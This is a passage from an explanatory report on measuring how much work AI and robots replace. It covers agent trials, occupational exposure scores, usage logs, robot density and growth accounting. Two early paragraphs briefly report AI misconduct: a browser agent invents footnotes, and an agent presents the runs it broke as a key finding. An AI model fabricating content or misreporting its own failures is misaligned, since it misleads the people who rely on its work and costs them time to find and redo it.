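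Epoch AI tried a third approach, giving models tasks that its own staff do. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested agents on three of his tasks, and they failed all three. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the group's website and newsletter, which takes him about two hours. Claude could not copy the whole text at once and worked block by block. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. The best model on METR's test at the time had a horizon of about five hours, longer than this task takes Ho.

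By October Epoch AI had run a larger trial, with six models and 11 tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

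Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65 percent of the criteria does not mean AI has come 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the token limit too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A person who received that report would have to discover the mistake and repeat the experiment, so meeting most of the criteria might have saved them very little time.

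The average also understates progress when testers remove tasks that AI has mastered, because the score on the remaining tasks stays low while the amount of automated work grows. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. To track replaced hours, Epoch AI would have to keep the retired tasks in the total and weight each one by the time its staff used to spend on it.

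Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. The trial covers one small research organization, whose staff know AI unusually well and can judge its work strictly. It is weak evidence about an insurance office, but such an office could easily copy the method.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
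|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Mostly self-contained software tasks | A program confirms the result | About 12 hours at 50% success (Opus 4.6) |
| GDPval | Products from 44 occupations | An expert prefers the AI's product or calls a tie | About 71% (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A reasonable client would pay | Under 5% in mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 11 tasks of its own staff | The work meets every criterion for an employee | 65% of criteria on average |

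### Exposure scores

Nobody can run trials like these for every occupation, so economists rate tasks by judgment instead. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock did this for large language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). For each task in O*NET, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They also marked tasks where this would be possible only with additional software built around the model.

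Each occupation gets three exposure scores. For example, a job might have 20 equally long tasks, of which a language model alone could speed up four and a model with extra software could speed up another eight. The narrow score counts only the first four tasks and is 20 percent. The broad score counts all 12 and is 60 percent. The middle score gives the eight software-dependent tasks half weight and is 40 percent.

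An exposure score is not the share of hours that AI could replace. If AI halves the time for each exposed task, a job with 60 percent exposure needs 30 percent fewer hours, and one with 20 percent exposure needs 10 percent fewer. The true saving could be larger, because a task counts as exposed if AI could cut its time by at least half, or smaller, if nobody builds the software that some exposed tasks require. "GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half.

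In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) turned this research into an official product. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* place each of 831 occupations in one of four groups, from low to very high. BLS combined five sources. Three are theoretical:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents how ten AI applications relate to the abilities that jobs require.
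- Eloundou and colleagues contributed their task ratings.
- Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply nearly the same rating scheme.

The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, draw on records of what people do with AI.

The sources use different scales, so BLS converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score in the same source. It filled in 211 missing values out of 4,155 with estimates. For each occupation, it took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks, then used a clustering algorithm to group the occupations by those two medians. The median of three ranks is the middle one, but the median of two is their average, so an occupation ranked 0.9 in Anthropic's data and 0.5 in Microsoft's gets 0.7.

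Ranks make the sources comparable but have no absolute meaning. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every occupation would keep the same rank and group. "Very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others. The categories therefore cannot show how much work AI could do this year or whether that amount is growing.

The three theoretical ratings are also out of date, because they are based on AI no newer than mid-2023, before agents could work through long tasks with software tools. All five sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so they miss the bottlenecks that arise when AI does one task and a person still has to do the other 19.

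The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) writes that a category is "not a worker replacement estimate", and that it is not a forecast of employment or wages or a probability of adoption. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff used exposure estimates to choose which occupations to study more closely, and that they adjust projections only where the evidence is convincing. Economists also use exposure scores to divide workers into groups and compare the groups' employment, which does not require the scores to measure replaced work.

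### Usage logs

Anthropic and Microsoft can see what people ask their AI systems to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, uses a language model to match conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Microsoft researchers match conversations with its Copilot assistant to broader work activities. Their measure, the AI applicability score, also depends on how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it could handle.

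Anthropic's observed exposure combines logs with the theoretical ratings. It counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up. Automated use, where Claude does the task with little human involvement, gets full weight, and assisted use gets half. If people hand Claude three of a job's ten equally long tasks and get its help with four others, observed exposure is 30 + 20 = 50 percent.

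The half weight is a convention, not a measurement. Assisted use counts the same whether it saves a programmer five minutes or an afternoon. Fully automated use may replace no hours if nobody would have paid a person to do the task.

The logs also record the task but not the user's occupation. If a shop owner asks Claude to review a lease, the conversation matches a task that O*NET assigns to lawyers, even though no lawyer used AI. BLS gives the same warning about both companies' data.

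One vendor's customers also differ from the workforce. In the first Economic Index study, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37 percent of conversations, while those occupations employ about 3 percent of US workers. BLS cautions that such data may overrepresent early adopters. Customers also switch vendors. If a bank moves its programmers from Claude to Copilot, Anthropic's logs shrink and Microsoft's grow, even though AI does the same work as before. Averaging the two companies' data reduces this problem, but neither data set includes ChatGPT, which handles billions of messages a day.

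Logs can also yield estimates of time saved. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. METR (2026) mentions in a progress report that it has tried a related analysis on transcripts of coding agents.

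Usage logs don't record how long the user works on the task after the chat, or how long a person would really have needed without AI, so the model has to estimate both. Half an hour of checking and fixing after the chat would cut the saving on a 90-minute task from 80 to 47 percent. Workers' own estimates of time saved have a different weakness, since people judge their own speed poorly.

People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, presumably those where it helps, so an average saving of 80 percent on those tasks gives no basis for applying that figure to the rest of the occupation. An economy-wide estimate would need the share of all working time that goes to such tasks. A vendor's logs cannot provide that share because they contain only work done with its product.

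### How exposed jobs become replaced jobs

Readers often skip these steps. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's time-horizon chart and suggesting, or openly claiming, that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce. The chart contains no data on employment or on any work outside its test suite.

News coverage also treated the best-known exposure figure as an estimate of how many jobs AI could replace. In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The BBC's headline was "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs".

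Goldman Sachs's economists classed 13 of O*NET's 39 types of work activity as ones that AI could do. They assumed that AI could handle these activities up to a difficulty of 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale, and they excluded jobs with a lot of physical or outdoor work. They then calculated the share of tasks exposed to AI in each occupation and estimated that about a quarter of all work in the United States was exposed. Extending the method to other countries, they estimated that about 18 percent of work worldwide was exposed and converted that share into a number of full-time jobs.

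The 300 million is therefore an estimate of the labor that AI could potentially do, in full-time equivalents. Four office workers who each have a quarter of their tasks exposed add one job to the total, even if no employer could do without any of the four. The estimate isn't based on trials of AI doing actual work, and it depends on a guess about how difficult a task AI could handle.

The same paper also estimated how many workers AI could replace, but this estimate got far less attention. It assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed and assist those in occupations with between a tenth and a half exposed. On that basis, AI could replace about 7 percent of US workers, assist 63 percent, and have little effect on the other 30 percent. The cutoff of one half was also an assumption. Employers might dismiss workers in occupations well below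 it if orders fell, or keep everyone above it if orders rose.

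## Robot density and estimates of jobs lost per robot

Exposure scores rate tasks that machines might take over. Industrial robots can be measured more directly, because manufacturers know how many they have sold and where they shipped them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, has counts for some countries going back to 1993, the longest-running attempt to compare the number of machines with the number of workers. The IFR's best-known statistic is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Economists have used the same counts to estimate that each additional robot in the United States reduces employment by 3.3 jobs.

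### How the IFR counts robots

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines the industrial robots it counts as manipulators, usually arms, that move along at least three axes, run automatically, and can switch to new motions and applications. A welding arm qualifies. So does an arm that mixes drinks in a bar, because the IFR includes machines with the mechanics of an industrial robot even when they are used outside industry. The storage and retrieval system of an automated warehouse doesn't qualify, and neither does equipment that can only assemble circuit boards. A driverless cart that carries parts around a factory is a service robot, which the IFR counts separately. If the cart has an arm on top, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot.

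Robot density can miss a lot of automation. A warehouse that replaces 50 people with a storage and retrieval system adds nothing to the robot count, while a factory that replaces two people with a welding arm adds one.

Nobody observes how many robots are in operation. Japan's robot association reports its own figure. For other countries, the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot leaves service after 12 years. Müller notes that a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested the true average might be closer to 15 years, but that low-cost robots, a recent trend, probably last less than five.

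Estimates of the robot stock depend heavily on how long robots are assumed to last. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), China's 2,027,190 robots made up 43 percent of the world's stock in 2024, which puts the total at about 4.7 million. The regional figures in the same summary add up to roughly 2.5 million robots installed from 2020 through 2024. If robots were assumed to last only five years, the estimated world stock would fall by almost half.

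### The 2024 figures and the Chinese revision

The International Federation of Robotics published these densities for 2024 in April 2026:

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 |
| Singapore | 818 |
| Germany | 449 |
| Japan | 446 |
| United States | 307 |
| Western Europe | 267 |
| North America | 204 |
| China | 166 |
| World | 132 |
| Asia | 131 |

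South Korea has about one robot for every eight manufacturing employees. Its large electronics and car industries, the country's two biggest buyers of robots, explain much of that. Singapore ranks second, despite its fairly small stock of robots, because it has few manufacturing workers. Mexico has only 62 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which brings the North American average far below the US figure.

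Density can also rise without any new robots. If a region has 10,000 manufacturing employees and 300 robots, its density is 300. If 2,000 of those jobs then move abroad, density rises to 375.

The largest error in the International Federation of Robotics' recent figures came from the number of employees. Its *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* reported that China had 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, up from 402 the year before, compared with 429 in Germany and 419 in Japan. The news that China had passed both countries spread widely.

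In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael calculated that China's 1.76 million or so robots in 2023 and its published density of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers implied only 37 million workers. That was close to the count for "urban non-private units" in China's statistical yearbook, a category that leaves out private companies. A national census for the same year found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people in the sector. Dividing the robots by 105 million employees gave a density of 167.

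In April 2026 the IFR switched to updated labor data from China's National Bureau of Statistics and published a robot density of 166 for China. The country's world ranking fell from third to 22nd.

The blogger's 167 and the IFR's 166 are close partly by luck. The blogger's figure is for 2023 and leaves out the self-employed. The IFR's is for 2024, when China had about 270,000 more robots, and it implies a workforce of 122 million, about what the census gives with the self-employed included. The IFR also reported that China's density had grown 17 percent in a year, so its revised figure for 2023 must be about 142. The revision therefore lowered the 2023 density by 70 percent, from 470 to 142, with no change in the number of robots.

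The revision was large enough to lower the world average. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global robot density in factories doubled in seven years* gave a record 162 for 2023, but the average for 2024 is 132, even though the world had more robots by then. A reader who compared the two releases without knowing about the revision would conclude that factories had become less automated.

Newer data do not change the picture much. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the world stock of robots grew 9 percent in 2025 and that China accounted for 59 percent of new installations. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*, released in November 2026, has the same three countries at the top.

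### How Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect on jobs

Robot density measures how many robots there are relative to workers, but not how those robots affect employment or wages. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) examines whether employment and wages fared worse between 1990 and 2007 in US commuting zones that were more exposed to robots. It compares 722 of these zones, which are areas where people tend to both live and work, and which together cover the continental United States. Over that period, the US robot stock grew by about one robot per 1,000 workers.

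The IFR records robots by country and industry, so nobody knew how many robots each zone had. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it from the industries in which the zone's people worked:

exposure of a zone = sum over 19 industries of (the industry's share of the zone's employment × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Exposure here is a number of robots per 1,000 workers, unlike the exposure scores of occupations. If carmakers add 50 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a zone with 10 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 5, and a zone with 1 percent has 0.5. Actual exposure rose by 0.27 to 0.67 in many parts of the country and by 5 to 10 in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas.

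Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots that an industry would have added simply by growing. If an industry's output and its number of robots both grow by 20 percent, they count no added robots.

Estimating job losses directly from American robot purchases would have been risky. A carmaker might buy robots because its union had won higher wages, and those wages could also cost jobs. A recession in Detroit would change both employment there and what local companies spend on robots. In either case, a correlation between robot purchases and job losses would not show that the robots caused the losses.

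Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict adoption in the same American industries, and based their estimates only on the predicted part. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, largely because their workforces were aging faster. A recession in Detroit does not lead French carmakers to buy robots. They left out Germany because it was too far ahead. The European data also covered the years before 2004, for which the IFR does not break down American robots by industry.

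The method fails if something other than robots affected the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Chinese imports are the obvious candidate, but controlling for them hardly changed the results. Zones with high exposure to robots after 1990 had also followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, which they probably would not have done if their industries had already been in decline.

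The car industry is a harder problem because its share of local employment explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure between zones, so any other trouble that carmakers had in those years could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the industry from the rest, they estimated that an extra car-industry robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra robot in other industries lowered it by 0.37 points. The similarity is reassuring, although the second estimate is much less precise.

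### Where 3.3 jobs per robot comes from

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main local estimate, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. For the country as a whole, they estimate reductions of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent.

Converting these into jobs takes one multiplication. The robots are per 1,000 workers, but the employment ratio is per head of population, and 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 people. One extra robot therefore costs

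0.002 × 1,670 = 3.3 jobs nationally, and

0.0039 × 1,670 = 6.5 jobs locally.

The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. The national estimate implies a loss of 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The local estimate implies a loss of 756,000 jobs, or 6.3 per robot, which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as about six.

The national estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot has a decimal that suggests more precision than the data can support. The local effect of 0.39 points has a standard error of 0.09, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.57 points, or from 3.5 to 9.5 jobs per robot. The national estimate is subject to that uncertainty and to the uncertainty of the model used to calculate it.

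The 3.3 figure is an estimate of net employment change per robot, though people often read it as the number of workers whose tasks a robot takes over. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a separate number for that. Based on engineering studies, they assume that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it performs, and they cite examples from three times a person's output in welding to nine times in smartphone assembly. This worker-equivalent of three is an input to the model that produces the 3.3. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since reasonable changes to the input have little effect on the estimate.

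### Why the local figure is larger than the national one

The six jobs lost locally per new robot include many that no robot could do. When a car plant cuts jobs, the workers who lose them spend less at local shops and restaurants and put off building houses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about two-thirds of the fall in labor demand in affected zones to local services and construction. That leaves roughly two manufacturing jobs lost per robot.

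Comparing zones shows only how they did relative to one another, so it misses any benefit that reaches all of them. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers in Arizona have money left over for other things, some of which people in other states produce. Shareholders across the country also receive part of the profits. Both effects create jobs outside the zone with the robots, and neither appears in the local estimate.

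Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the gains in other zones with a model in which zones trade with one another. They assume that customers switch fairly easily between goods from different zones (an elasticity of 5), that robots cut costs by 30 percent in the tasks they take over, and that zones share the country's capital income. The estimated gains elsewhere offset nearly half of the local losses, which lowers the estimate from six jobs lost per robot to 3.3. They advise more caution with the national estimates than with the local ones.

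In an earlier draft of *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated that each robot eliminated 5.6 jobs nationally, or 3 if they counted only the decline in the industries that used robots most.

| Estimate | Area | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft, 1990–2007 | Local | 6.2 |
| 2017 draft, 1990–2007 | National | 5.6 |
| 2017 draft, most robot-intensive industries only | National | 3 |
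| Published version, 1990–2007 | Local | about 6 |
| Published version, 1990–2007 | National | 3.3 |
| Published version, 1990–2014 | Local | 4 |
| Published version, 1990–2014 | National | 2.3 |

The local estimate of jobs lost per robot barely changed between the draft and the published paper, while the national estimate fell by 40 percent. Most of that drop must come from changes to the model, which by 2020 included local services and income from capital.

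The last two rows show that with seven more years of data, the loss per robot falls by about a third, both locally and nationally, while the effect on wages grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected areas kept adjusting, which may have reversed some of the early job losses. The estimated number of jobs lost per robot therefore depends on how long after the robots' arrival researchers measure it.

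Even at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, robots had a small effect on total US employment. They eliminated 400,000 jobs over 14 years, and on the local measure, Chinese imports caused a decline about 2.5 times as large. It would be meaningless to multiply 3.3 by the world's five million robots to get 16.5 million lost jobs, because the estimate is for the United States in 1990–2007, China has the largest share of the robots, and studies of other countries have reached quite different results.

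### Results from other countries and industries

In their pioneering *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used the same IFR data to compare industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank.

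The two studies partly answer different questions. Graetz and Michaels asked whether industries that installed more robots employed fewer people. A shop that closes because the nearby car plant has shrunk belongs to another industry, so their estimate does not attribute its lost jobs to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo include those jobs because they count everyone who works in the area.

The results also depend on which industries are compared. Graetz and Michaels compared manufacturing industries that bought many robots with industries that bought hardly any, and these differ in many other ways. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work?*, argue for looking only at manufacturing, where the industries are more alike. When they did so, the effect on labor productivity fell by half, and the effect on wages switched from significantly positive to significantly negative. The smaller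 productivity effect was significant only when they controlled for the age and other characteristics of the workforce. In their 2021 working paper, they found no effects once they extended the data to 2008–2015.

This critique is about productivity and wages, but it also matters for jobs, because a smaller productivity gain offsets less of the displacement. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots reduce employment when they save companies little money and raise it when they save a lot. If the true productivity effect is half of Graetz and Michaels's estimate, job losses are easier to explain.

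The same objection is weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo, who also analyzed manufacturing separately. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a wage bill about 0.9 percent lower across all industries and about 0.8 percent lower within manufacturing.

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States, but robots there seem to have done less harm to total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to German regions and found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. Existing staff often stayed with their employer and took on other tasks, while most of the harm fell on young people entering the labor market. Early evidence on AI also shows employers cutting hiring before they cut staff.

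Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, found the opposite in Japan between 1978 and 2017, where cheaper robots led to more robots and more jobs. They used changes in the prices of different kinds of robots, which affected some industries more than others. Cheaper welding robots, for instance, benefited carmakers more than electronics companies, which need robots mainly for assembly. One plausible explanation for the job gains is that Japanese manufacturers used their lower costs to sell more, as happens when demand is elastic.

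*Will Robots Replace Workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024), a meta-analysis of 644 estimates from 33 studies, suggests that robots have a small average effect on employment. It reports signs that researchers were more likely to publish negative estimates, and after correction for this bias the average effect was close to zero. An average near zero is compatible with losses in the United States and gains in Japan, so it is a poor guide to any single country. But it does show that the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is at the pessimistic end of the range. Studies of individual firms that buy robots are also hard to interpret, because a growing firm may take business from its rivals.

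### Why the ratio does not carry over to AI agents

Jobs lost per AI agent would be harder to define than jobs lost per robot, because robots are reasonably uniform. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that robots come in a handful of standard types and that average prices range only from about $44,000 to $88,000 between sectors. Each robot also has a buyer and usually stays in one factory for years, so the IFR can count robots annually, though it can miss a few that a dealer exports without telling the manufacturer.

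An AI agent has none of these properties. A programmer can start one session that launches twenty others, each of which ends within minutes. Whether that counts as one agent or 21 depends on a software setting. A company can also give the same work to one fast agent or to several slow ones. Li and Bye's estimates for the chips shipped through 2027 range from 33 million agents to 1.9 billion, depending mostly on the model. If AI had eliminated a million jobs, that would be about one job lost per 33 agents using the low estimate and one per 1,900 using the high estimate.

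The quality of AI agents also changes faster than that of robots. A welding robot from 2007 did roughly the same work in 2014, so an estimate from one period at least described the same machine in the next. An AI company can replace the model behind millions of agents overnight. By the time researchers published a ratio based on two years of employment data, it would describe software no longer in use.

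AI agents are also harder to link to places than robots are. Acemoglu and Restrepo could link robots to places because a car factory's robots are in the factory. An agent runs in a data center that may be on another continent from the people whose work it does, and it can work for an insurer and a law firm on the same day. Researchers can still sort workers by how much AI could affect their occupation, but they would need another source for how much work agents did in each occupation.

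Robot counts also depend on definitions. The IFR leaves out warehouse systems that replace people just as robots do, because they serve a single purpose. A count of AI agents would have the same problem with an automatic reply function in an email program, or with a script that an agent wrote once and that has since run every night without any AI. The script would still replace a bookkeeper's work, but it would not be counted as an agent.

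## Growth accounting and national productivity data

Counting machines is unreliable without an agreed definition of one machine, but economists can also look for machine work in national statistics on output and hours. If machines take over part of what people do, each hour of human work should produce more. US government statisticians publish labor productivity, or output per hour, every quarter, and analysts have converted its growth into numbers of jobs. This approach works for any technology, including AI agents, but it also picks up everything else that changes output per hour.

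### The growth-accounting identity

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of labor, capital and a remainder, which economists call total factor productivity (TFP):

output growth = labor share × growth of hours + capital share × growth of capital + TFP growth

The labor share is the part of output that workers receive as pay, and the capital share is the rest. Growth accounting uses these shares as weights because, in competitive markets, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when the economy uses one percent more of that input. Statisticians measure every term except TFP, which they calculate as the remainder.

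Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and the labor share is 60 percent. Hours contribute 0.6 points of output growth and capital contributes 1.6, so TFP growth is the remaining 0.8. Labor productivity grows by 2 percent, the difference between output growth and hours growth. Capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per hour of work, accounts for 1.2 points of that, and TFP growth accounts for the other 0.8.

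AI can affect both capital deepening and total factor productivity (TFP). When a firm buys servers to run its own AI agents, it adds to the capital stock. An ordinary return on that spending shows up as capital deepening, and any gain beyond it shows up as TFP. TFP also includes the effects of better management, busier factories and errors in measuring prices.

### From productivity growth to "jobs replaced"

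The usual conversion into jobs takes today's output, divides it by an earlier year's output per worker, and compares the result with actual employment:

jobs replaced = (output now ÷ output per worker then) − workers now

The result equals today's workforce times productivity growth since the earlier year. If 100 people each produce 50 percent more than their predecessors did, the formula gives 50 jobs replaced, whether the increase came from a robot, a better product or a change in the price index.

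The best-known application is *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015), a Ball State University report on US factories. Hicks and Devaraj wrote that producing the output of 2010 at the productivity of 2000 would have required 20.9 million manufacturing workers, but factories employed only 12.1 million. Their table gives 20.3 million instead of 20.9 million, which leaves 8.2 million jobs "not filled due to productivity".

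Factories lost only 5.6 million jobs in those ten years, so the formula attributes more job losses to productivity growth than occurred. This is because output was about 14 percent higher in 2010 than in 2000, and the formula assumes that without productivity growth, factories would have sold just as much and hired 2.5 million extra people to make it. Hicks and Devaraj acknowledge that customers would have bought less, and they call the number an illustration.

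Their more famous figure, that productivity explains almost 88 percent of the job losses, comes from a different calculation. It treats the change in manufacturing jobs as a sum of changes in productivity, trade and domestic demand.

| Cause | Share of job losses, 2000–2010 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 87.8% | 4.96 million lost |
| Trade | 13.4% | 0.76 million lost |
| Domestic demand | −1.2% | 0.07 million gained |
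| Total | 100% | 5.65 million lost |

Dividing job losses among separate causes assumes that the causes don't overlap. If import competition closes the least efficient factories, average productivity rises, and the calculation attributes those lost jobs to productivity growth rather than to imports.

### Why productivity growth does not identify automation

Nearly half of the 8.2 million unfilled jobs are in one industry, computers and electronics. It employed 1.1 million people in 2010, but the formula implies that it would have needed 5 million at its 2000 productivity. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, calls this claim absurd.

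The industry's huge productivity growth came mostly from the way statisticians treat better products. They convert sales into real output with a price index that they adjust for quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a faster computer, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones, although the factory may need just as many people to build them. Houseman considers the adjustment correct for measuring output, but it makes output per worker rise sharply without any change on the factory floor.

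The computer industry produces about 13 percent of manufacturing's value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs). Its measured output grew by 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016, while the rest of manufacturing grew by 45 percent. Over that period, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment as a whole. Faster productivity growth in manufacturing accounts for 85 percent of that gap. When Houseman removed the computer industry from both the manufacturing and private-sector figures, productivity accounted for 39 percent of the gap and slow growth of factory output for the other 61 percent.

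Quality adjustment matters for cars too. From 2000 to 2007, the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's real output rose by about 3.5 percent a year.

Moving work elsewhere also raises measured productivity. Suppose a factory has 1,000 employees and a value added of $100 million, and it hands the work of 100 cleaners to a contractor for $3 million. Value added falls to $97 million and the number of employees falls to 900, so value added per employee rises by almost 8 percent, even though nothing has been automated and the same people may still be doing the cleaning. Houseman describes two large American furniture plants that survived a surge of Asian imports in the early 2000s. One made furniture that customers assemble at home and had mechanized its finishing stage, while the other imported all of its wooden furniture from China.

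Agency workers cause a similar error. During the 1990s, manufacturers took on about a million more temporary workers, whom statisticians count in the service sector. If they had been counted in manufacturing, the sector's employment would have risen 1.3 percent over the decade instead of falling 4 percent.

The choice of starting year also matters. In the blog post *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, Campbell (2017) applies the formula to 1987–2000 and finds that manufacturing employment would have risen by 60 percent without productivity growth. Yet factory employment was fairly stable in the 1990s, and productivity growth, if anything, slowed after 2000, so productivity growth alone cannot explain the collapse in jobs in the 2000s.

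Hicks and Devaraj tried to correct for foreign inputs by subtracting the growth in purchased materials, but this barely changed the figures for most industries. Automation may still have eliminated many factory jobs, and Houseman accepts that it may have done so in the car industry, but the 88 percent figure cannot show how many. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that US robots had eliminated 400,000 jobs by 2007, about a twelfth of the 5 million job losses that Hicks and Devaraj attributed to productivity, although the periods differ and robots are only one kind of automation.

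### Reading displacement from the labor share

Economists can't separate automation from other sources of productivity growth using output per worker alone. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses each industry's labor share, the fraction of its value added that is paid to workers. In the paper's model, automation always lowers the labor share because income that workers used to earn goes to the owners of machines. Technology that makes people more productive at their existing tasks changes it little, and new tasks for people raise it.

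They follow the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor:

wage bill = GDP × the sum over industries of (labor share of the industry × the industry's share of GDP)

From this they derive a formula for its growth:

change in wage bill = productivity + composition + substitution − displacement + reinstatement

The composition term covers shifts of activity between industries with high and low labor shares. The substitution term covers the response to changes in the cost of labor relative to capital. Displacement and reinstatement determine how work is divided between machines and people.

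Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, a drop of 5 percent, while wages rise faster than the cost of machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines and people replace each other only moderately easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.8), so labor's share of income should rise as labor becomes relatively more expensive. If their model predicts a rise of 1 percent, the unexplained change is −6 percent, which they count as displacement. In an industry with a tenth of all employment, this would lower national labor demand by 0.6 percent. If the labor share rises more than the model predicts, they count the difference as reinstatement.

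| Contribution to growth of the US wage bill per person, percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (growth of GDP per person) | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Composition and substitution | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.33 |

Displacement and reinstatement almost canceled out in the four decades before 1987. After 1987, displacement was nearly 50 percent higher and reinstatement was a quarter lower. Even so, about three-quarters of the slowdown in wage bill growth came from weaker productivity growth. The displacement rate of 0.7 percent a year is a share of the wage bill. It cannot be read as a share of jobs, because employers can respond to lower demand for labor with fewer jobs, lower pay or both.

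Displacement is estimated as a residual, so it includes anything else that lowers an industry's labor share. Offshoring labor-intensive work lowers that share, and the estimates correlate with offshoring. Firms that gain market power keep more of their income as profit, and firms that face little competition for workers can pay them less. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that changes in either kind of power could distort the results. Displacement may also be underestimated, because if an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, only the net change appears. The estimated effect of new tasks may be too small for the same reason.

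The residual appears to contain some real automation. It is larger in industries that adopted more robots, had more routine jobs in 1990 or used more automated factory equipment, even after controlling for offshoring and Chinese imports. These correlations support the direction of the estimate much more than its size.

Recent data are ambiguous in the same way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labor share in US nonfarm business fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI displacement would lower the labor share, but so would a profit boom, even without any displacement, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent in a year.

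### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

Researchers can also use growth accounting to predict productivity gains from savings on particular tasks. For example, an insurer with 1,000 employees and value added of $100 million might replace 50 claims handlers, who cost $3 million a year, with an AI service that costs $1 million. Producing the same insurance then costs $2 million less, a TFP gain of 2 percent. In general, the gain equals the affected tasks' share of costs (here 3 percent) times the percentage saved on those tasks (67 percent).

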